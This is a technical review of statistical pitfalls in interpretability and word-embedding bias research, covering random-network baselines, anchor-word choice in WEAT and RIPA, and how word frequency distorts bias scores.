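Almost any set of category vectors in 2,048 dimensions will form a simplex, so the simplices are not a finding about language models. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. Measuring how closely held-out words cluster at the corners would be informative.

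The right angles also depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues only subtracted the average vector, the cosines moved away from zero. They take this as support for their way of measuring angles. It also means that the right angles do not hold in the model's original coordinates, where most researchers compute projections.

An experiment on changing the output is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. These changes are dot products between the direction and differences of unembedding vectors, so they are the same for every text. The researchers also used the same words to build the direction and to test it. The change in log odds between mammals and reptiles had a standard deviation of 1.22, so many individual pairs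 shifted noticeably.

Two papers from 2026 support a narrower version of the claim. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), hierarchical geometry is real but does not require exactly perpendicular concept directions. In word2vec, a static embedding, the first principal components separate the broad branches of a WordNet hierarchy, and later ones separate the finer branches. The paper derives this pattern from how often words appear near each other and finds it in language models too. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the original method covers only the unembedding layer and concepts that fit in a single token, so it could not handle, for example, the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player.

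### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, and some spots appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeated the exercise with BERT after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged the token vectors in each sentence. They then projected the sentences onto the principal components of every layer, which ranked the sentences along each component, and tested whether each set of projections correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned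 nothing. A simple probe trained on the same vectors also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences not used to train it.

With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 reaches p < 0.05. If someone tests 20 components in each of 12 layers, about 12 of the 240 tests will fall below that threshold by chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect these weak correlations to remain significant after a correction.

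However, correcting for multiple tests cannot remove a real correlation. Positive and negative reviews contain different words, and a random network produces different vectors for different words. Suppose this gives a true correlation of 0.1 between sentiment and position along some component. A sample correlation of 0.1 has a p-value of about 0.08 with 300 sentences and 0.0015 with 1,000. With 10,000 sentences, it would remain significant after correction for many thousands of tests. With more data and stricter statistics, the researcher would only become more confident that the ranking tracks sentiment, which is true, and would not learn that training had nothing to do with it.

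### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The same paper distinguishes four problems that people often lump together. The examples in this table apply them to rankings.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result reflects an accident of the sample or the number of tests | A new set of prompts gives a different order |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | The concept does not lie along any single direction |
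| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Directions for honesty and formality put the personas in the same order |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | Sentiment words in the prompts determine the order, and the researcher concludes that the model has learned to judge sentiment |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Correcting for multiple tests addresses the estimation error, and comparing the trained model with random networks addresses much of the mismatch, because it can separate what the model learned from what was already in the text.

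*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny network. Two internal units, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone looking for the part of the network that produces the output can keep only A, only B, or both, and each choice reproduces the output perfectly. No amount of ordinary data can distinguish these explanations. But forcing A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the explanation that includes only B, because the network outputs 1 and that explanation predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only A in the same way.

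This example is about parts of a network, but directions have the same problem, as Klein's restaurant reviews showed. Tests with random weights or random labels can't show which of two linked concepts a ranking reflects.

### Testing against random networks

For a formal test, the researcher applies the same method to many randomly initialised copies of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value formula is the same as for random shuffles, so 20 copies can give a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 copies in each of three probing experiments.

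Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences much better than chance. But no layer beat the random networks by a statistically significant margin, although the gap tended to grow in later layers. This doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The test used the average vector of each sentence, which preserves much information about its words even in a random network. It also trained each probe on only 900 sentences with 768 dimensions each, so the probes could easily overfit, which may have hidden some of the trained model's advantage.

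For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. Much of the information is available from the individual tokens before the first layer processes them.

In the last experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors for their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. For comparison, the researchers made copies of the network with randomised layers but kept the trained token vectors. Probes on the token vectors alone had an R² of about 0.45, and probes on the output of the random layers had an R² of about 0.38. The trained network's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 times the spread among the random copies. This improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't necessarily large, because the random copies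 differ very little from one another.

### Descriptions of features in random transformers

The problem also affects scores that researchers use to judge whether a model's features are interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders in the normal way on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues had instead kept the model intact and made the autoencoder partly random.

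For each autoencoder, a Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 features based on the text that activated them. It then judged whether the tokens highlighted in a passage matched a feature's description. An AUROC measured how well these judgements agreed with the feature's actual activity. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, but in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower relative to the trained ones.

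Scores fell close to chance in a control where Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that "small" no longer had a consistent representation. The scores therefore depend heavily on whether a token has the same input vector each time it occurs, and much less on whether the model has learned anything.

This happens because a typical feature in the random models responded to a single word, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". Such a feature is easy to describe correctly, but it only shows that the word is present. In contrast, one feature of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to words about economic development in general.

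To measure this difference, they computed the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each token's share of the activity. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in deeper layers in trained models but not in random ones. Only the trained model had features whose activity was spread over many tokens and that still matched their descriptions. High entropy alone isn't enough to show that a model has such features, because the control with inconsistent tokens also had high entropy.

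Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score can't show that autoencoders succeed on trained models, not that they fail. Their evidence comes from one family of models, and other methods separate trained from random networks better. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in the raw dimensions of hidden states, reports average AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for random versions. Of 175 features, 11 reached 0.75 in one random model and none did in the other two. The paper attributes the scores above 0.5 to similarities between token vectors that survive random layers. But if the token vectors were also random, related words would not have started out similar, and part of the excess may instead come from searching for the best dimensions. The comparison used only one random version of each model.

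### When a positive result on a random network is correct

A critic could object that a random network is a poor stand-in for a dead salmon. The salmon's brain did not respond to the photographs, but a random network's hidden states contain information about its input text, so a probe may correctly detect sentiment in them.

A random layer can even preserve every ranking that a direction gave before it. Suppose the layer multiplies each vector x by an invertible matrix W. For any direction w, the direction v = (Wᵀ)⁻¹w satisfies v · Wx = w · x, so v gives the same ranking after the layer as w did before it. For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Of the five words from the first section, nurse moves from (2, 5) to (9, 7) and pilot from (6, 4) to (16, 10). Their projections onto (1, 0) were 2 and 6, and their dot products with (1, −1) are now also 2 and 6. The other three words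 keep their values too. A trained probe can find the new direction even though the layer itself is untrained.

Real transformer layers do more than multiply by an invertible matrix, so they may lose some information or make it harder for a linear probe to find. Heap and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why random layers might preserve the sparse structure of language, in which each text involves only a few of many possible features. They also find signs that random networks can increase this sparsity, but they do not determine which effect matters more.

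Whether a positive result is false therefore depends on the claim. A random network's hidden states can contain information about sentiment even though the network has not learned to represent it. The claim that a trained network learned to represent sentiment therefore depends on how much better it does than the random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech, where a layer that does no better than the random networks can still contain plenty of grammatical information.

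The choice of which parts to randomise determines what the comparison tests. In the geography experiment, the token vectors were trained, so their R² of 0.45 reflects something the model learned. Randomising only the layers tests what those layers add, and randomising the token vectors as well would test what training contributed as a whole.

The paper also suggests random rotations of the hidden states as a baseline. These can test claims about single neurons, but they are not useful for projection rankings. If a researcher rotates all the vectors and then rebuilds a difference-in-means direction, the direction rotates with them, so the dot products and the ranking do not change.

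A trained model may use a piece of information even if its probe scores match those of a random network. For example, it might pass a sentiment word through its layers almost unchanged and then use it to choose the next token. A probe could then score the same on both networks, even though only the trained model uses the word sensibly.

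## How much does a bias ranking depend on the chosen anchor words?

Replacing "she" and "he" with another gendered pair can move an occupation from the female side of a ranking to the male side. Gendered pairs in word embeddings point in broadly similar directions, much more so than random word pairs, but they differ enough that a score from one pair is unreliable for a single occupation. Most of the evidence comes from static embeddings, where the anchors are single words and easy to swap.

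### The gender direction

In a 2016 study, Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. They chose these anchors because both words are common and have few other meanings, whereas "man" can also be an exclamation or a verb. The order was similar in a second embedding, trained on web text with a different algorithm (a rank correlation of 0.81), but both rankings used the same two anchors.

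To rely less on any single pair, they took the difference vectors of ten pairs, including woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, and scaled each to length 1. They called the first principal component of these vectors the gender direction, g. It explained most of the variance. With ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, which are nearly perpendicular, each component would explain only roughly a tenth.

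The first component can dominate even when the pairs agree only loosely. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, found an average cosine of 0.5 between the difference vectors of the same ten pairs, compared with 0.00 (standard deviation 0.09) for random pairs of words. The gender pairs do have something in common, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. If every two pairs had exactly this cosine, the first component would still explain (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55% of the variance.

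The zero point of such a direction is not necessarily neutral. In the Google News embedding, the word "male" lies on the female side of g, though "female" lies further to that side. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" are the cause.

Anchors that do not mention gender can also produce a gendered list. When the same researchers subtracted "football" from "softball", the occupations at the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. They estimated that the gender direction accounts for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" but none of the similarity between "pitcher" and "softball". Someone who saw only this end of the list could reasonably label the direction either "sport" or "gender".

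### Direct bias, WEAT and RIPA

Three scores are common in this literature. Direct bias, also from Bolukbasi and colleagues, is an average over a list N of words that should be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ.

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is and is usually 1. For a single word, researchers use the signed cosine, which shows which side the word lies on.

Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017. It compares a word with two sets of anchors, A and B:

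s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B.

The full test compares two lists of target words, X and Y, such as science words and arts words. Its effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words).

A permutation test then reshuffles the target words between X and Y. The word score s is a projection, because it equals the dot product of the word's unit vector with the difference between the average unit vectors of the two anchor sets.

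The third score is the relational inner product association (RIPA), from Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. It is the dot product w · b, where b is the first principal component of the differences between paired anchors. For a single pair (x, y), this becomes

RIPA = w · (x − y)/|x − y|.

In the earlier example, "nurse" is at (2, 5). If we use invented positions of (1, 4) for "she" and (4, 1) for "he", subtracting "he" from "she" gives (−3, 3), which has length 4.24. The dot product of this difference with "nurse" is −6 + 15 = 9, so RIPA is 9/4.24 = 2.12. Dividing that by the length of "nurse", 5.39, gives a cosine of 0.39. For WEAT, the cosine of "nurse" is 0.99 with "she" and 0.59 with "he", and subtracting the unrounded values gives a word score of 0.41. All three scores put "nurse" on the female side.

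The table adds "pilot" at (6, 4) and a second pair, "queen" at (3, 7) and "king" at (4, 4). Positive scores are female.

| Score | nurse, she–he | pilot, she–he | nurse, queen–king | pilot, queen–king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the direction | 0.39 | −0.20 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| WEAT word score | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.08 | −0.14 |
| RIPA | 2.12 | −1.41 | 4.11 | 1.90 |

With the second pair, the RIPA score for "pilot" changes from male to female, even though the cosine between the two difference vectors is 0.89. The WEAT score stays male because "queen" has a longer vector than "king", and WEAT divides by the length of each anchor vector separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues object to this division because the length of a word's vector depends partly on how common the word is. If all vectors have length 1, the three scores for a single pair differ only by a constant factor and give the same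 ranking.

### Replacing one pair with another

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected RIPA to be robust to the choice of pair. If an embedding reproduced the statistics of its training text perfectly, RIPA for a single pair would be proportional to log(p(w|x)/p(w|y)), which compares how often the word w appears near each of the anchors x and y. This ratio is the same for every pair if the pairs form perfect analogies. They wrote, for example, that using king–queen instead of man–woman would have a negligible effect.

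Zhang and colleagues made that replacement for 320 professions in the Google News embedding, and the RIPA score changed sign for 91 of them (28%). This is consistent with the derivation, which assumes that the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. The sign changes show that real pairs don't meet that assumption closely enough.

The angle between two directions explains why so many signs change. Two directions separated by an angle θ give a word opposite signs if its projection onto their plane falls within one of two wedges, each of angle θ. If the words are spread evenly around the origin, the share with opposite signs is 2θ/360°. For the typical angle of 60 degrees between gender pairs, that share is one third. A share of 28% corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees, or a cosine of 0.63, so two clearly related pairs can still give opposite signs to more than a quarter of the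 words.

Zhang and colleagues then compared all ten pairs from the 2016 study, treating each pair as an annotator who labels every profession male or female. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.42 for RIPA and 0.45 for direct bias, which they show is identical to the WEAT word score for one pair of scaled vectors. At a kappa of 0.42, two pairs disagree on up to 29% of professions on average. Only about a quarter of professions got the same label with all ten pairs. "Surgeon", for example, was male by RIPA with she–he but female with woman–man.

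The choice of pair mattered more than the choice of formula. With the pair held fixed, RIPA and direct bias had an average kappa of 0.83. Capitalizing the anchors also had an effect. For RIPA, kappa was 0.80 between she–he and She–He but only 0.04 between gal–guy and Gal–Guy. The form of the ranked word mattered too. Direct bias with she–he placed "surgeon" on the male side and "surgeons" on the female side.

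The figures on signs probably overstate how unstable the order is, because a profession's score can change sign without its rank changing. If one anchor pair shifts every profession equally towards "female", many signs change but the order does not. Words near zero also change sign easily without moving far. The figures are directly relevant to claims that a particular occupation is "male-biased", because those claims depend on the zero point.

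Zhang and colleagues also found that switching pairs moved a profession's RIPA score by at least one standard deviation of the scores of some 48,000 common words in 66% of cases. Unlike the changes of sign, these changes cannot all come from words whose scores stay close to zero, but a shared shift could still explain part of them.

Direct bias identifies a word's gender more accurately with some anchor pairs than with others. On 26 animal names with a definite sex, such as "lioness", the published kappas imply that it was right for 20 names with she–he. With female–male, the most literal pair, it was right for 14, barely better than the 13 expected from guessing.

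### Getting a chosen result from WEAT

If the result depends on the anchors, a researcher can look for anchors that give the answer they want. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed this with the words "door" and "curtain".

| Anchors | Effect size | Published p-value | Published conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| masculine against feminine | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more male than "curtain" |
| girlish against boyish | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
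| woman against man | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more female than "curtain" |

The effect sizes here can only be 2 or −2. With one word in each target list, the standard deviation of the two scores is half their difference, so dividing the difference by the standard deviation always gives 2 or −2. A tiny difference therefore gets the same effect size as a large one. The second row is inconclusive only because of the order of the anchors, since putting "boyish" first would turn −2.0 into 2.0.

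The p-values of zero are also an artifact. WEAT counts only the shuffles that score strictly higher than the real arrangement, and two words can be assigned to two lists in only two ways. Counting the real arrangement, as Phipson and Smyth recommend, gives a p-value of 0.5 instead of 0. The example therefore proves that the result can reverse direction, but not that both results would be significant in a properly calculated test.

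Longer lists reduce both problems. With eight words in each target list, there are 12,870 ways to divide the 16 words, so the smallest proper p-value is about 0.00008, and the effect size is no longer fixed at 2. But the permutation test still reshuffles only the target words, so the researcher can't tell from a low p-value whether the result would hold with different anchors.

### Shuffled and random anchors

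*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 sets of anchor words, or "seeds", from 18 widely cited papers. Seven of the papers reused sets from earlier bias research. Some sets already contained what they were supposed to measure. For example, one list for "domestic work" included "mom", so any comparison of women and men on that list is partly circular.

In one test, they imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than another. They took six published sets of female words and measured how similar each was to a set of unpleasant words, first in embeddings trained on reviews of romances and then in embeddings trained on reviews of history and biography. Some sets showed no significant difference between the genres, and others showed a large one. The scholar's answer would therefore depend on which paper the words came from.

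Antoniak and Mimno also rebuilt the gender direction from New York Times articles in three ways, using the ten original pairs, the same words in shuffled pairs, and random word pairs. This table lists words at the two ends of each ranking of the vocabulary.

| Anchors | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Original gender pairs | herself, ms, her, she, pregnant | his, himself, syndergaard, baseball, pitching |
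| Shuffled gender pairs | outcomes, son, father, mother, aunt | md, garcia, hood, male, potentially |
| Random pairs | likelihood, eurozone, incentive, downturn, setback | danced, garcia, hood, tales, photographed |

The original pairs clearly separate female from male words, and the random pairs do not. (Syndergaard is a baseball pitcher.) But the random direction also gives a fairly coherent list, which someone could easily label "economics against the arts". Its most extreme word, "danced", has a cosine of −0.59 with the direction, further from zero than any word on the gender direction. "Hood" and "garcia" appear at an end of both other rankings, perhaps because both directions partly align with a dominant dimension of this embedding.

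Shuffling the pairings matters because the method uses the principal component of the differences between paired words, and those differences depend on which words are paired. Pairing "she" with "father", for example, adds a difference between pronouns and family words, and the component may reflect that instead of gender. Shuffling cannot change a difference-in-means direction, because the average of the paired differences equals the mean of one set minus the mean of the other, whatever the pairing.

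For pairs about social class, such as richest–poorest, however, shuffling produced a first component that explained more of the variance than the original pairing did. The share of variance explained is therefore not a reliable sign that a direction represents the intended concept.

Antoniak and Mimno found further evidence for this using artificial anchor sets, each made from a random word and its four nearest neighbours. They scored pairs of sets by coherence, the difference between the two sets' average ranks along the direction the pair defines, scaled from 0 to 1. A set about similarities and distinctions scored almost 1 against a set about murder and assault. Among pairs from published research, career against family scored 0.93, and Black against white surnames scored 0.05. The artificial and published sets were scored on different texts, so their exact scores are not comparable. Still,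 two arbitrary topics can be almost perfectly separable, so high coherence shows only that the two anchor sets differ.

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from scratch and reproduced most of these results. "She" and "his" ranked near the same end of their direction from shuffled gender pairs. In the original study, the first component explained less variance when the anchor sets were similar, but the replication found little or no such trend in the two sets of book reviews.

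### Outlier pairs

A principal component can also leave out what the pairs have in common. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove this with a two-dimensional example in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*. Suppose two pairs have differences of (−2, 4) and (−2, −4). Both point left, and their average is (−2, 0), but the first component is vertical because the sum of squares is 32 vertically and 8 horizontally. A word at (0, 1) therefore gets the maximum direct bias of 1, even though it is equally similar to both groups of anchors on average, while a word at (1, 0) gets 0 despite being more similar to one group than to the other.

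Schröder and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT with 25 pairs of gendered words. The differences between the paired words were very weakly correlated with each other, and the first component mostly followed two pairs that differed greatly from the rest. Removing those two made the component represent the other 23 better.

Two pairs can outweigh 23 others if their differences are much longer or if they point in the same direction. For example, if 23 differences of length 1 are all perpendicular to each other, each contributes 1 to the sum of squares along its own direction. Two identical differences of length 1, perpendicular to the other 23, contribute 2 along theirs, so the first component points exactly in their direction. The average of all 25 would have a cosine of only 0.38 with those two and 0.19 with each of the others. Averaging limits the influence of the outliers here, but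 it can't create a common gender direction if the pairs don't share one.

### The number of dimensions

Direct bias also depends on the embedding's number of dimensions, a setting that has nothing to do with gender. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings with different numbers of dimensions on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles. Direct bias fell steeply as the number of dimensions rose. It varied more with the embedding's settings than with the choice of text, and in some cases the number of dimensions determined whether Twitter or Wikipedia appeared more biased.

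They attribute the decline to a general shrinking of cosines, because the cosines between random words shrank as well. The average absolute cosine between random directions is about 0.11 in 50 dimensions and 0.046 in 300. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a direct bias of 0.08 for 327 occupations in 300 dimensions and took it as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. That value is less than twice the random average in 300 dimensions and below the random average in 50. It may still reflect real bias, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline.

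The order of the professions was more robust. Rankings from small embeddings were unstable, but rankings from embeddings with at least 128 dimensions agreed well with one another. A ranking can therefore stay mostly the same under a change that makes the average score meaningless.

Mirzaev and colleagues also resampled the anchors and the neutral words many times to see how much direct bias varied between samples. The choice of words affected the score less than the number of dimensions did, but still enough to matter when comparing embeddings. An embedding of Reddit's politics forum had a higher average direct bias than one of its pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation between samples (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum, and that difference was much more reliable (p < 0.001).

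### Repairs

Averaging over pairs reduces the influence of what is specific to each pair. Suppose each pair's direction combines a shared part with a part of its own, and any two pairs' directions have a cosine of 0.5. A single pair's direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part, and the average of ten has a cosine of 0.95. The averages of two separate sets of ten pairs would have a cosine of 0.91 with each other and would give opposite signs to roughly 14% of words, compared with 33% for two single pairs.

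Averaging still requires choosing the pairs, and a word that is neutral with respect to one set of pairs may not be neutral with respect to another. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that removing the difference between "man" and "woman" from a word may not remove the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman".

Another option is to report how much the scores vary instead of averaging them. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) computes RIPA for every combination of a feminine and a masculine anchor, and reports the minimum, median and maximum for each word. If the range for "surgeon" includes both positive and negative scores, the direction of its measured bias depends on which anchors are chosen. The range widens as the number of combinations grows, so ranges from anchor lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

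Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object to averaging many cosines before testing them, because this hides how much they vary. They model the individual cosine distances instead. For each protected word, such as "she" or "muslim", their model estimates the average distance to four sets of words: its own stereotypes, other groups' stereotypes, ordinary human attributes and neutral words. The model estimates these averages together, so that estimates for words with little data also use data from the other words, and gives an 89% interval for each average.

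The intervals were wide, which cast doubt on many differences that had looked convincing as single numbers. In an embedding trained on Reddit, gendered words had an average distance of about 0.6 to gender stereotypes and 0.9 to neutral words, but they were about as far from their own gender's stereotypes as from the opposite gender's. Without the control words and the split into groups, the distance to stereotypes could easily have been misread as strong bias.

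Their simulation of WEAT without any bias is less convincing. They drew random cosines for two groups of eight words and reported that about 38% of samples had an effect size at least as extreme as the 1.27 in their example. By a standard calculation, this share should be below 1% for 16 independent scores. Their case for showing uncertainty doesn't depend on the 38% figure, but it shouldn't count as evidence that WEAT often finds large effects in noise.

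The model also has limits when applied to projection rankings. Its intervals describe anchors such as "she", not individual professions, although a researcher could reverse the roles. It treats the distances to related words, such as "hairdresser" and "stylist", as independent evidence, which probably makes some intervals too narrow. It also can't be used to judge whether the word lists were a good choice.

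The third fix is to check that the pairs agree before combining them. Schröder and colleagues recommend comparing each pair's difference with the others and with the principal component, which would have exposed the two outliers in BERT. They suggest that a single direction may not be enough if most pairs correlate only weakly. If it isn't enough, no single ranking can represent the concept.

Removing outliers after seeing the result gives researchers another way to reach a preferred answer, so they should set the removal rule in advance. Pairs can also agree with each other without measuring the concept they are labelled with. Ten pairs that each contrast a formal word with a casual one would agree closely even if a researcher had labelled them "gender".

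For language models, the same check can use groups of examples instead of word pairs. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, for example, compares separate halves of the data. This comparison can't detect a flaw that both halves share.

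## Which bias and meaning-change findings were traced to word frequency?

Word frequency explains much of three findings from static embeddings: that common words are associated more with men than with women, that negative associations of Black names predict racial attitudes across US regions, and that rare words change meaning faster than common ones. The well-known analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" is flawed for a different reason, which is that the software that produced it could not return "doctor" as an answer.

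### How frequency enters a score

An algorithm such as word2vec adjusts a word's vector each time the word occurs in the training text, so a common word may get millions of adjustments and a rare one only a few hundred. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier evidence that frequency affects both the length of a vector and its position. A longer vector has a more extreme projection onto any direction. Scaling all vectors to the same length removes this effect, but common and rare words still lie in different regions of the space.

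In an invented two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for gender and the second for frequency, with positive values for common words and negative for rare ones. "She" is at (2, 1) and "he", which is more common, is at (−2, 2). The direction from "he" to "she" is (4, −1), divided by its length of 4.12. A common word with no gender association, at (0, 3), has a projection of −0.73, and a rare one at (0, −3) has a projection of 0.73. Scaling both words to length 1 changes these values to −0.24 and 0.24. The common word still projects toward "he" and the rare one toward "she", only because "he" is more common than "she". If "he" and "she" were equally common, the projections of the common word and the rare word would both be zero.

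Real anchors often differ in frequency. In the English Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

### Gender bias in shuffled text

Valentini and colleagues measured bias with the WEAT word score, using eight female and eight male anchor words, and began with two ready-made embeddings. One was trained with GloVe, an algorithm that fits vectors to counts of how often words appear together. In that embedding, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned strongly male and less common words leaned female. In the other, the Google News embedding, the 100 most common words leaned much further towards male than the rest.

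This pattern might arise because common words really do occur more often in male contexts. To test this, Valentini and colleagues trained new embeddings on Wikipedia and on five copies of it in which they had randomly shuffled all the words. Shuffling preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, so no word in the copies could have a real association with women or men.

Common words still leaned male with both word2vec and GloVe. The bias grew with frequency, and for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times, it was large compared with the spread of scores. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with word2vec.

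A score based directly on counts, log(P(x|A)/P(x|B)), largely avoided the problem. It compares how often the word x appears near female words (A) and near male words (B). In the shuffled text, it showed a slight male bias that was about the same at all frequencies. However, it is noisy for rare words and misses indirect associations, such as those through a synonym.

The experiment shows that frequency alone can produce a gender bias, but it doesn't measure how much of the bias in real text comes from frequency. An algorithm has little else to learn from shuffled text, so frequency may affect the vectors more there than it does in real text. The result also doesn't refute every study that used such scores. For example, Garg and colleagues found in 2018 that the scores of professions tracked the share of women working in them. Frequency could explain this only if it were also related to that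 share.

### Changing the frequency of "he"

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues tested the effect in real text in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022). They deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until the word occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" still occurred more than three million times. They then scored each of 4,384 words by its cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he".

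With GloVe, as "he" became rarer, common words moved towards "she" and rare words moved towards "he". When "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle" and "art" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" looked more male than "wrestler". With word2vec, only very common words moved this way. With fastText, all words shifted towards female, which changes claims about individual words but not necessarily how the words rank. Similar effects appeared for the pairs african–european and rich–poor.

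The reversals with GloVe depended on an extreme imbalance. When "he" occurred 10,000 times, it was about 330 times rarer than "she", whereas in the original text it is 3.4 times more common. But other anchors can easily be this imbalanced. In the anchor lists from the shuffling experiment, "her" occurs about 650 times as often as "hers".

To remedy this, researchers can choose anchors of similar frequency or duplicate documents until the anchors are balanced. Both are difficult with long lists, because each added or duplicated word introduces another imbalance.

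### Why random directions can miss the problem

A random-direction control doesn't change the trained embedding, so any effect of word frequency on the vectors remains. In the invented example, the direction from "he" to "she" had a cosine of −0.24 with the frequency axis. In 300 dimensions, random directions have a typical cosine of only 0.058 with that axis, and fewer than one in 10,000 would align with it as strongly. Suppose a list of male-typed jobs differs from a list of female-typed jobs only in being more common, and the vectors vary equally in all other dimensions. The gender direction will then separate the lists better than almost any random direction, and the researcher will conclude that the separation reflects gender.

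The random-direction control behaves differently if frequency dominates the variance. Valentini and colleagues took 100 words from each frequency range, scaled their vectors to length 1, and found that the first two principal components closely followed frequency. In such an embedding, many random directions will also sort words by frequency, so the gender direction may not outperform them. The researcher could not tell from this result that frequency was the cause.

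Repeating the whole procedure, including the training, on a shuffled corpus reveals the artifact. Shuffling the corpus preserves word frequencies but scrambles the contexts, so any systematic bias that remains can't come from the contexts. Shuffling the labels of the ranked words doesn't reveal the artifact, because the two lists do differ in frequency. Comparing the embedding with random vectors doesn't reveal it either, because random vectors contain no frequency information.

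The drawback is the computing time that retraining takes. On a four-core desktop computer, GloVe took about 50 hours for each shuffled copy, with 100 iterations of about half an hour each. For a large language model, the control would take about as much computation as training the original model. Matching the words or prompts for frequency takes far less, but it only works for frequency differences that the researcher knows about.

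### Black names and regional racial attitudes

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, tested whether the language of a region reveals its racial attitudes. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Many areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding, so they first trained one on a mix of tweets from all areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

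For each area, the researchers used WEAT to measure how much more strongly Black names than White names were associated with unpleasant rather than pleasant words. A higher score means more anti-Black bias. They compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation. These included implicit bias, measured with a reaction-time test, and explicit bias, measured by how much more warmly people said they felt towards White than Black Americans.

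The table shows how strongly the WEAT score predicted each measure, with all variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1. An asterisk marks p < 0.05. The standard controls include poverty, education, population and census division.

| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
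| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Share of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five relations were significant both without controls and with the standard ones, which would normally count as robust. None was significant once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in an area's tweets, as a share of all appearances of the test's names.

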